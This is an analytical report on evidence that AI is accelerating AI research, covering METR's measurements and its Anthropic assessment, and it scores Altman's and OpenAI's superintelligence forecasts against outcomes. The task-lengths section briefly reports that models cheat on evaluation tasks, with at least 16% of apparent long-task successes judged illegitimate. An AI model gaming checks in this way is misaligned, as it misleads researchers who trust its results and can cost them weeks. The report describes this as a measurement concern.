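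The first set of cuts sharply reduced training for a while. The second mostly moved chips to other models, so restricting a single model may slow the loop less than it first appears to. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, nevertheless expects AI progress "to increasingly be bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring", according to Kahn. If he is right, the formulas above all omit a constraint on the loop.

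### METR's newest tests of judgement

Independent measurements are especially valuable here because the companies choose which internal figures to publish. The newest are METR's results for public models, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

METR's collection now includes much longer tasks, along with some that call for judgement. Progress on tasks with checkable answers continued along an exponential trend, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But when models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

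The first of these failures matters a great deal because designing good tests is an ordinary part of AI research. A researcher has to decide what is worth measuring and work out how a model might score well without having the ability being tested. No program can immediately score those judgments, so it is hard to train a model to make them. If this work makes up 20% of a project and people still do all of it, Amdahl's law limits the overall speed-up to fivefold, as long as the mix of work stays the same. A fivefold speed-up would be an enormous change, but the loop would still need people.

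### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence of a speed-up comes from Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of work with the company's internal data. METR's staff looked at unreleased models' scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free tokens for the work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

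METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It measured this with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall uncertainty was wider than that interval, and it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

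The result depends quite heavily on how the analysis is done. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from other developers lowered the figure to 1.4. The result also depends on models the public has never used. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that with public models alone, one could argue for a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model and no other change in pace.

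Readers cannot check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR also said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Still, Anthropic's private figures also indicated that AI was speeding up its research. In August it had told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's private central estimate was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

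### How much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI

A company can improve its models faster for reasons other than AI doing research, such as a better training method or more chips. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called the estimate very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, but thought other factors had probably helped in late 2025.

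Kwa's figures for Anthropic's code allow a rough check on the timing. The table applies his simplest formula and Greenblatt's rule to each of three quarters. It assumes that researchers once spent half their time coding, AI helps only with code, every line is as useful as before, and the chips are unchanged.

| Quarter | Code per person, compared with 2021–2024 | Researcher speed-up | Speed-up of research |
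|---|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2025 | 2.5× | 1.6× | 1.3× |
| First quarter of 2026 | 5.8× | 2.4× | 1.6× |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 8× | 2.8× | 1.8× |

On these figures, AI could not have doubled the pace of research in late 2025, which fits METR's suspicion that something else contributed. By mid-2026, AI could account for most of a doubling. But the last column depends on a line of code being worth as much as before. If half the lines are padding, the figure for the second quarter falls to about 1.5.

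Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks doubling overall progress would take a much larger boost to researchers. A model's capability depends on both training compute and methods. If AI speeds up only the methods, they have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter about equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the speedup in methods, or roughly four to nine times. After allowing for the easy ideas researchers have already used up, she estimates that labour must speed up about tenfold.

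Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her own estimate, but neither number is well supported. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) judged that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because its sample was small and its questions were coarse and poorly framed. People also tend to judge poorly how much AI helps them. Kwa's lower estimate for the spring and Cotra's for the autumn could both be right if the models improved very quickly in between. If they didn't, some of the acceleration probably had another cause.

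The most convincing alternative explanation comes from *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread that nostalgebraist updated after METR published its assessment. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed no such change that year, but sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later.

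Epoch AI's measurements support the first half of that story. The best score on its index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI also found a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in METR's task lengths from October 2024. A separate Epoch AI analysis found an acceleration in three of four measures, with reasoning models improving roughly two to three times as fast as other models. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused the acceleration. So the pace can double without AI doing the research, and the doubling at Anthropic does not by itself prove there is a loop.

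Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes a different objection, that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but did not count the chips researchers use to test their ideas. If AI made its researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong reason to give them more chips for experiments. Counting the growth in chips for experiments reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

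If progress went 1.9 times as fast and the extra 0.9 is divided between the causes, METR's 80% share for AI means that AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. With a share below half, the figure would be less than 1.45. Even the lower figure would be substantial, and an eightfold rise in code is hard to explain as pure waste. But the material Anthropic removed includes METR's reasons for the 80%, so the public has little basis for preferring the higher figure.

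*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) splits the feedback loop in AI research into three stages: better models provide more research labour, more labour produces more total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Davidson now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he had believed. Research has also sped up without a matching acceleration in compute, which counts against the view that a shortage of chips would stop AI from helping at all.

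Davidson still thinks compute could become a bottleneck later, or that the best new methods might appear only in much larger training runs. He considers continued acceleration more likely than he did before, but says it "could go either way". That seems right, because METR's data covers about a year of faster progress, and a single acceleration looks much the same at first whether the loop is about to speed up or fade. Davidson is less confident than the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that shortened its timelines after METR's assessment.

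### Task lengths

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to its success rate. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the horizon measures task difficulty, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes, and may be able to keep running all day.

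In spring 2026, METR estimated that the best public models could complete tasks that take people about 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 61 hours, at a 50% success rate. At an 80% success rate, the estimate fell to about an hour and a half. METR thought the companies' internal models could probably handle tasks of 16 hours or more at 50% and three to four hours at 80%, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The drop in task length at the higher success rate is a good reason not to leave models unsupervised on a long research project.

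These numbers allow a rough test of OpenAI's claim about its research intern. If success declines smoothly as tasks get longer, the public figures imply that a model would finish a task of three eight-hour days about 39% of the time. Newsroom America reports that the horizon doubles every four months. At that rate, six months of growth would raise the success rate on three-day tasks to about 56% by September. OpenAI's claim is therefore consistent with METR's trend if a system that fails nearly half of these tasks still counts as an intern.

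That estimate probably overstates the agents' abilities. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, while real research depends on old conversations and half-documented code. METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its earlier collection had too few tasks that long. Models also cheat, and Metavert reports that reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks of more than eight hours to be illegitimate. In a laboratory, a researcher who missed such a case could waste weeks building on a false result.

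### Developer trials

Task lengths measure what agents can do alone, but a company also needs to know whether agents save its people time. METR has tested this with experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects. The programmers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided for each one whether they were allowed to use AI.

In the first trial, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster. This mismatch is a good reason to be wary of the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff report, though the tools are much better now and people have much more experience with them.

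METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. On 24 February 2026, four days after Altman's interview at Express Adda, METR (2026) reported that tasks now took the returning programmers 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, though both confidence intervals included no effect.

By then AI had become too popular for the experiment to work properly. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made it harder to find people willing to work without AI.

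The trial therefore left out many of the tasks where AI helped most, and METR concluded that the true speed-up was probably larger than the trial measured. When Altman spoke in New Delhi, the only randomised trial METR had completed showed that AI slowed programmers down. Its replacement had failed, partly because programmers no longer wanted to work without AI.

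## How Altman's and OpenAI's earlier forecasts turned out

Altman had been giving public dates for AI progress for almost three years before his February 2026 forecast in New Delhi, and some of those dates have now passed. He and OpenAI have mostly been right about what AI models would be able to do, though they were once far too cautious. They have done worse when the outcome also depended on customers, other companies or physical machines. None of their deadlines for superintelligence had arrived by December 2026, so the kind of forecast Altman made in February has not yet been directly tested.

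### Dates for superintelligence

In May 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, by Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, called it "conceivable" that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. Six weeks later, Sutskever and his colleague Jan Leike wrote in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* that superintelligence seemed far off but "could arrive this decade", while acknowledging a lot of uncertainty about the pace.

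In *The Intelligence Age*, a blog post of 23 September, Altman (2024) wrote that superintelligence was possible "in a few thousand days (!)", though it might take longer. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*, pointed out that 2,000 days is five and a half years and 5,000 is almost fourteen. Counted from the day of the post, 2,000 days end in March 2030, 3,000 in December 2032 and 5,000 in June 2038. "A few" usually means at least three, so the 2030 date is a generous reading.

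Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that in September 2025 Altman told Die Welt he would be "very surprised" if by 2030 no model could do things that people cannot. That December, ten weeks before the New Delhi keynote, he wrote in OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025) that OpenAI was "almost certain to build superintelligence" within ten more years.

| Statement | Date it implies | Time ahead | Altman's or OpenAI's confidence |
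|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | May 2033 | 10 years | "conceivable" |
| July 2023 | End of 2029 | 6½ years | "could" |
| September 2024 | March 2030 to December 2032 | 5½ to 8 years | "possible" |
| September 2025 | 2030 | 4 to 5 years | "very surprised" if not |
| September 2025, discoveries beyond people | September 2027 | 2 years | "very plausible" |
| December 2025 | December 2035 | 10 years | "almost certain" |
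| February 2026 | February 2028 | 2 years | "may" |

Altman's forecast dates vary partly because he gives them with different levels of confidence. He could consistently believe that superintelligence may come by February 2028 and that it will almost certainly come by December 2035. Suppose "almost certainly" meant a 95% chance. If he spread that probability evenly over the ten years to December 2035, he would put the chance of superintelligence by February 2028 at about 21%. If he thought it equally likely to arrive in any year, given that it had not arrived already, the chance would be about 48%. "May" could mean either figure, or one well outside that range.

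Altman's and OpenAI's forecast date for superintelligence moved earlier between July 2023 and February 2026. The time remaining fell by about 54 months while 31 months passed, so the common joke that AI forecasters always put the breakthrough the same number of years away is mostly unfair to them. The largest change came after *The Intelligence Age*. The middle of its range of 2,000 to 3,000 days is July 2031, and 17 months after it was published, Altman was talking about early 2028.

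The joke fits the last few months of the series better. In September 2025 Altman expected that within "another couple of years" AI would make discoveries that would start to feel like superintelligence. In February 2026 he still put early superintelligence a couple of years away. This is weak evidence that the date was slipping, because five months is a small difference for such a loose phrase and the two descriptions are not quite the same.

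Altman had made a much bolder forecast in February 2025, when he wrote that anyone in 2035 should be able to command as much intellectual capacity as everyone in 2025 had together. If all 8 billion people did this at once, machines would need 8 billion times humanity's capacity. If machines matched humanity's capacity at the end of 2028, theirs would then have to grow 26-fold every year for seven years. But if only one person in a million did it at any moment, 3.6-fold growth a year would be enough, close to the recent growth in computing power. Altman did not say how many people he had in mind.

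In July 2023, OpenAI set another deadline, giving a new team four years to solve the alignment of superintelligence. It also gave the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured up to that point. Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, put the deadline at mid-2027 in the podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (AXRP, 2023). OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both men had left. The deadline has not passed, but OpenAI said in September 2026 that it did not yet know how to get safely to "aligned, full RSI".

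The original plan left about two and a half years between solving alignment and the end of the decade. Under Altman's February forecast, the gap would be seven months, even if somebody solves alignment on time.

### Forecasts that have fallen due

Altman (2025) made the best-known short-term forecast in his blog post *Reflections*, writing that in 2025 the first AI agents may "join the workforce" and materially change what companies produce. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, gave examples of tasks for agents, such as filling in paperwork and booking hotel rooms.

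A year later, Newport's *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* (2026) argued that none of this had happened. In one example, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spent fourteen minutes failing to choose an option from a drop-down menu on a property website. Newport also cited Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, who thought the industry had been predicting too much and that "the Decade of the Agent" was a better description than the year of the agent.

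Newport is right about hotel bookings but too harsh about the forecast as a whole, which on balance came true in software and failed in most other office work. He concedes that coding agents had become very good, and programming is a large part of what software companies do. By the end of 2025, the jump in code per person at Anthropic was a material change in at least one company's output. Altman had also written only of the "first" agents.

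Altman judged his forecast more favorably in June 2025, when the year was only about half over. He wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that 2025 had already "seen the arrival of agents that can do real cognitive work". This was an easier test than the one in his forecast, because it concerned what agents can do rather than what companies produce. METR's first trial, which later found that AI slowed programmers down, was still running at the time.

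In the same post, he predicted that 2026 would "likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights". That came true by a wide margin. By September, OpenAI's models had helped solve more than 100 mathematical problems that had been open for decades, OpenAI researcher Tejal Patwardhan said at the company's developer conference (Constantin, 2026, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*).

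OpenAI's own version of this forecast was much too modest. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), published on 6 November, OpenAI said it expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026. It was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in "2028 and beyond", though it said it could be wrong. Six months after the post, one of OpenAI's models settled the unit distance problem. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came a year and two weeks after the post, more than thirteen months before the start of 2028.

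OpenAI underestimated AI progress over the next twelve months, even though it had strong commercial reasons to promise large discoveries and its researchers could see unreleased models. AI companies therefore don't always exaggerate. The forecast may prove more accurate for other sciences, where AI had produced nothing as important as its best mathematics by December 2026.

The research intern forecast is harder to score. Altman announced the goal in an October 2025 livestream, calling it "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). He also wrote on X that the company "may totally fail at this goal". In September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached the intern goal by its own measurements. At the conference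 later that month, Altman told developers, without repeating either caveat, that the company had predicted a year earlier that it would get there within twelve months.

At the same event, Patwardhan said that OpenAI's models now complete more than a third of day-long research tasks without human help. If their success rate falls with task length as steeply as in METR's tests, they would finish about a fifth of three-day tasks alone. OpenAI's claim to have met the goal is still plausible, but the company chose the goal, the definition and the measurements.

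Two clear failures were not about new research or better models. In July 2022 Altman wrote that Helion, a fusion company he had invested in, was on pace to get more energy out of a fusion reaction in 2024 than it put in. Helion did not do so that year. OpenAI had also hoped that ChatGPT would have a billion weekly users by the end of 2025. According to The Information, it was still just short of that number in late July 2026.

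| Forecast or goal | Made | Due | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helion gets more energy out of fusion than it puts in | July 2022 | End of 2024 | Missed |
| AI agents join the workforce and change companies' output | January 2025 | End of 2025 | Met in software, missed in most other work |
| ChatGPT has a billion weekly users | Before the end of 2025 | End of 2025 | Missed by about seven months |
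| AI has novel insights | June 2025 | End of 2026 | Met |
| Automated research intern | October 2025 | September 2026 | Met by OpenAI's own measurements |
| AI can make very small discoveries | November 2025 | End of 2026 | Met, and much too cautious |
| Robots that do tasks in the real world | June 2025 | End of 2027 | Not due, and too vague to score |
| Automated AI researcher | October 2025 | March 2028 | Not due |
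| AI can make more significant discoveries | November 2025 | 2028 or later | Met early in mathematics |

The forecast that robots would do tasks in the real world is too vague, because robots have welded cars for decades and robot vacuum cleaners also fit the description. Altman presumably meant general-purpose robots that can do many jobs in places nobody has prepared for them. An assessor could ask, for example, whether a company sells a robot that can clear a table, load a dishwasher and make a bed in an unfamiliar home.

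### How much the record proves

Six of the forecasts in the table have either reached their deadline or come true before it. Three were right, two were wrong, and the one about agents had a mixed result. This is a very small sample, and the conclusion depends heavily on which forecasts are counted.

A reader might start with even odds that Altman and OpenAI are careful forecasters, whose dated claims come true 80% of the time, or salesmen, whose claims come true half the time. Three successes and two failures are about two thirds as likely from careful forecasters as from salesmen, so the reader's confidence that they are careful forecasters should fall from 50% to 40%. But the two failures concerned fusion and user numbers, which have little to do with superintelligence. Counting only the three successes, which were all about what AI can do, would raise that confidence from 50% to 80%.

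Two of those three predictions, "novel insights" and "very small discoveries", are nearly identical, and the same mathematical results fulfilled both. If they count as one, the reader's confidence rises only to 72%.

Altman rarely gives probabilities, so no one can check his calibration, meaning whether things he gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. His forecast about agents used the word "may", so he could have defended it even if they had stayed useless throughout 2025. The research intern was a goal as well as a forecast, and OpenAI could put more people and chips on it as September approached, so success there is evidence of good engineering as well as foresight. OpenAI can also put more people and chips on superintelligence, but that will produce it on schedule only if the necessary methods exist.

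Altman does sometimes lower expectations, which suggests that he isn't only seeking hype. In *Reflections* he was confident that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. Two weeks later, when rumours spread online that the company had already built it, he denied it and told fans to cut their expectations by "100x" (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*).

Altman has also acknowledged that such forecasts can be badly wrong. When OpenAI released an image generator in April 2022, he recalled that a decade earlier most people had expected AI to take over physical work first, then intellectual work and perhaps, someday, creative work. It seemed to be happening in the opposite order.

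Which forecasts succeeded is probably more informative than how many did. Altman's and OpenAI's forecasts were most accurate, or were too cautious, when a model could do the whole job and somebody could check the answer quickly. Their forecasts were too early when customers had to change their habits or a machine had to work. The research half of Altman's superintelligence example resembles the forecasts that succeeded. The other half, running a major company, looks much more like the ones that were too early, because it depends on employees, regulators and a board being willing to hand over control.

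### The March 2028 milestone

If "a couple of years" means two, Altman's February forecast puts early superintelligence one month before OpenAI expects to have an automated AI researcher. Fortune (2026) describes the automated researcher as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. The order seems wrong, because a system that does better research than the best scientists should be harder to build than one that can do research mostly on its own.

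Altman could mean that the automated researcher would be an early superintelligence. A company could run thousands of copies of it day and night, and each might be superhuman at some parts of the work. This reading removes the conflict but makes the February forecast much less dramatic, because Altman would mostly be giving a grander name to a goal he had announced four months earlier.

He could also have meant "a couple" loosely. If early superintelligence came in February 2029, OpenAI would have eleven months to go from an automated researcher to superintelligence, which is possible if that researcher speeds up progress a great deal. But superintelligence would then arrive after the end of 2028, too late to meet the condition Altman attached to his claim about data centres.

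The other obvious explanation is that Altman changed his mind. The day after the keynote, he said takeoff would be faster than he had first thought, and the October goals may reflect his earlier view. But OpenAI repeated the March 2028 date in September 2026, after seven more months of rapid progress. If OpenAI expected superintelligence by February 2028, it would have good reason to move up the date for the step that comes before it. However, it might also keep an old public target because it is easier to meet.

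The November 2025 post makes the change of mind harder to believe. OpenAI was then "pretty confident" only of "more significant discoveries" from 2028 onwards, which is far less than one would expect from superintelligence. Some of the gap arises because the company was describing what it was confident about, while Altman was describing what he thought merely possible. Still, in fifteen weeks he greatly raised the upper end of what OpenAI was willing to say, and the only reason he gave in New Delhi was the progress in mathematics and physics.

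The two dates are consistent if "early superintelligence" means something close to the automated researcher. If it means something more capable, either it would have to follow the automated researcher almost immediately, or Altman's deadline would have to be looser than his words suggest.

### Statements after February

In August 2026 Altman told TIME that OpenAI was "not quite yet" at AGI, but that by the end of the year it would have an internal system he would call AGI. Of all his forecasts, this one has the nearest deadline, 31 December 2026, and may be the hardest to check, because the system would be inside OpenAI and Altman would decide whether to call it AGI.

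The statement helps fill a gap in the New Delhi forecast, because Altman never said how long he expected a takeoff to last. If AGI comes at the end of 2026 and early superintelligence in February 2028, the takeoff would last about fourteen months.

TIME noted in January 2025 that OpenAI has historically defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system", so an outsider could ask how often people have to step in. According to OpenAI's September report, researchers still often had to intervene on tasks of a working day or less. Unless that has changed a great deal, it would be hard to call an internal system highly autonomous.

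Altman has also used the term "AGI" loosely. He told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", then said a few days later that he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", according to *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*, a news item reposted on techyes.pages.dev. He added that AGI would still take many medium-sized breakthroughs. So an announcement in the last days of December would mean little without test results.

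He is even looser with "singularity", the hypothetical point when AI advances too fast for people to follow or control. In July 2026 he said that the world was practically in it already, as Jucan (2026) reported in Romanian in *Șeful OpenAI spune că am ajuns în „singularitatea”*. Just over four months later, on 6 December, he said on a podcast from the investment firm a16z that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". Taken literally, the two remarks conflict, because the second puts the singularity in the future. He was probably describing the same feeling both times, and neither remark should be counted as a forecast.

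Altman was more careful about dates on the podcast. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that he could not make a confident prediction about 2029 and did not offer that year as a deadline for anything. He expected AI to end the common cold and perhaps design space elevators, but gave no dates for either. *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that he wanted AI companies to agree on limits to how fast AI can improve itself.

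Altman avoided predictions because, after using OpenAI's newest internal models, he no longer trusted his intuition about what models could and could not do, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼最新预言摊牌* (2026), a Chinese article about the interview. In a translated transcript, 凤凰网's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西* (2026), he says the order in which inventions will arrive is very hard to predict, but the overall trend is certain.

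That position is reasonable, since a person can be sure that models will get much stronger without knowing what the world will then look like, but it fits poorly with a dated forecast. In February Altman said what might be true at the end of 2028, 34 months ahead. In December he would not make a confident prediction about 2029, which was only 25 months away.

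## How others received the forecast and what they predicted

In February 2026, Altman's date for early superintelligence was unusually early. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expected even AGI to take at least five years. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for expecting a fast takeoff, had dates more than a year later than Altman's. By November, the group's dates were slightly earlier than his. Much of the remaining dispute was about whether an AI that can do AI research would quickly become good at everything else.

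### At the summit

Hassabis spoke in New Delhi shortly before Altman's keynote, so he was not replying to it. Business Today (2026) quotes him as predicting AGI "maybe in the next five to eight years", or 2031 to 2034, although the same article reports his forecast as the end of the decade. He may have given a slightly earlier estimate elsewhere at the summit, since MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) quotes him as saying "maybe within the next five years".

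Altman therefore expected superintelligence about three years before Hassabis expected AGI, a lesser milestone. Much of this gap comes from their definitions. Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all human cognitive abilities, including creativity and long-term planning, according to Outlook Business' *We Are at a Threshold Moment*. OpenAI's definition is narrower, covering only economically valuable work. Altman might therefore consider a system an early superintelligence if it did better research than any scientist, even if it could not plan a year ahead and so fell short of Hassabis's AGI.

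When asked whether current systems matched human intelligence, Hassabis said "I don't think we are there yet", according to NDTV's *AI Can Win Math Gold But Miss Easy Sums*. He wanted systems that keep learning from experience, but companies freeze today's models after training them. He also said that models can plan over short periods but not over years. He complained too of "jagged intelligence", his term for how a model may solve an Olympiad problem and then get an elementary one wrong, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why AI Still Cannot Match the Human Brain* explains.

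Of Altman's two examples, these gaps matter much more for the chief executive. An executive has to learn which managers exaggerate, remember what the company promised a supplier, and stick to a plan for three years, whereas a model can prove a theorem using what it learned in training and the notes it makes along the way. In 2026, models produced mathematical proofs but ran businesses at a loss, which fits this difference fairly well.

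Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was closer to Altman on what AI would be able to do. He told the summit that the world was "increasingly close to what I call the country of geniuses in a data center", meaning many very capable AI agents working together. This nearly matches Altman's claim about 2028, but without the date.

Amodei put more stress on the delay between models having an ability and organisations using it. The Core's *Superintelligence To Diffusion Gap* (2026) reports that he thought models were already strong in software engineering and biomedical work, but that friction inside organisations held back their use. Even if the technology stopped improving that day, he said, its economic impact "could be much greater than it is because it just takes time".

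Vishal Sikka, the founder of the business software company Vianai, described a developer who had used AI coding tools to rebuild a large public service alone in 14 days. The work had previously taken 15 people nine months, so the developer needed 200 to 300 times less labour, depending on whether the 14 days include weekends. This is a single anecdote, and rebuilding a service is easier than designing one. Sikka limited his praise to "people who know what they are doing with AI". He argued that businesses would get the full value of AI only when developers had dealt with the models' hallucinations (confident false statements) and their poor understanding of the real world.

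Speakers at the summit used "superintelligence" to mean different things. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, talked about "personal superintelligence", a system that would help people manage their health, projects and daily lives. A very good assistant could do all of that without outperforming even one scientist.

Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, did not dispute the pace but worried that AI was "accelerating faster than our institutions, our governance frameworks, and even our intuition". Altman made a similar point the next day or so, when he said the world was not prepared.

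Some coverage of Altman's visit soon shifted to his comparison of the energy AI uses with the energy it takes to raise a human. The row over that comparison was easier to fit in a headline than his forecast, a conditional sentence about data centres. DeepLearning.AI's *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* did not mention the forecast.

### The main objections

Some critics think language models are the wrong kind of system. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has argued for years that a system trained mainly on text cannot build a proper model of the physical world, and that human-level AI will need a different design. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long made a related argument about reasoning. But neither argument rules out superintelligence in principle. In September 2026, Marcus wrote in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*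 that the claim that machines are superintelligent was not yet true, "though presumably true eventually".

Critics have a poor record of predicting AI progress in mathematics. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted something like the mathematical breakthroughs of 2026, and that Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". OpenAI's models solved a Millennium Problem fourteen months later.

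But LeCun could accept every theorem that AI has proved and still expect the same systems to fail at running a warehouse. So his objection is now weak against the prediction that AI will do superhuman research in a few fields, and much stronger against the prediction that it will run a major company. Altman's best answer is that the missing abilities are research problems. Continual learning, for example, depends on software and training methods that researchers can test on computers. If AI is speeding up that kind of work, it may help develop the abilities it lacks.

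Another complaint is that Altman's claim is too vague to be proven wrong. This applies more to his phrase "early versions of true superintelligence" than to his claim about the end of 2028, which at least has a date and two quantities to compare.

Altman could have been more precise, as the AI Futures Project's milestones show. The group defines two of them by a choice that an AI company would make:

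| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | The company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers without AI. |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. |

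No company will have to make these choices, so somebody would have to estimate what it would do. But the definitions make clear which of Altman's meanings a forecaster is talking about. An AI that outdid scientists only at AI research would be a SAR, while one that could run a major company better than any executive would have to be something close to a TED-AI.

The objection that AI abilities spread slowly has the best evidence behind it but weakens Altman's forecast the least. Todd reports that AI assisted 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, while most forecasters had expected about 4%. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning $100 billion a year. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, had expected only $90 billion by the end of the year. Adoption was faster than expected but still small, since $100 billion is less than a thousandth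 of the world economy. Most forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

Altman can accept all of this. He said himself that society has more inertia than people in AI assume, and a system can be superintelligent even if nobody uses it. Slow adoption counts against his forecast only if "intellectual capacity" means work that machines actually do, or if nobody will believe an AI can run a real company until one does. The Core reports that he also told the summit that cheaper healthcare, education and manufacturing could speed up growth, and that "it'll be very hard to outwork a GPU in many ways". Slow adoption counts more heavily against these economic claims, because a hospital, for example, has to adopt a system before the system can lower its costs.

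### Forecasts before November 2026

The AI Futures Project became famous for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over programming early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. A week before Altman's keynote, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario with what had happened, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, and found that progress on what they could measure was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

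The scenario placed superintelligence 32 months after its publication. At 65% of that pace, it would take 49 months, until about May 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo put the whole takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. They thought slower growth in computing power and staff might delay it further, not counting any help from AI itself. Taken literally, Altman's "couple of years" ended in February 2028, about fifteen months before the date for superintelligence in their rescaled scenario.

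Their dates then moved towards Altman's. In April the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder, the date he thought as likely to be too early as too late, from late 2029 to mid-2028. By July they put the pace at about 75%, which would bring superintelligence in late 2028.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines were only slightly shorter but their method was better. They had been extrapolating METR's time horizons without knowing how long a task an Automated Coder would need to handle. They now preferred to estimate how many times as fast AI makes programmers, subtract one, and see how quickly the remainder doubles. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, for example, the remainder is 0.5. Two doublings bring it to 2, which means programmers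 work three times as fast.

Larger groups of experts had expected much slower progress, at least in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers with papers at leading conferences. Their median date for AI solving an open mathematical problem as important as a Millennium Problem was about 2054, which was 28 years too late. Superforecasters also did badly. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026) points out in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that, in a 2022 tournament, they gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

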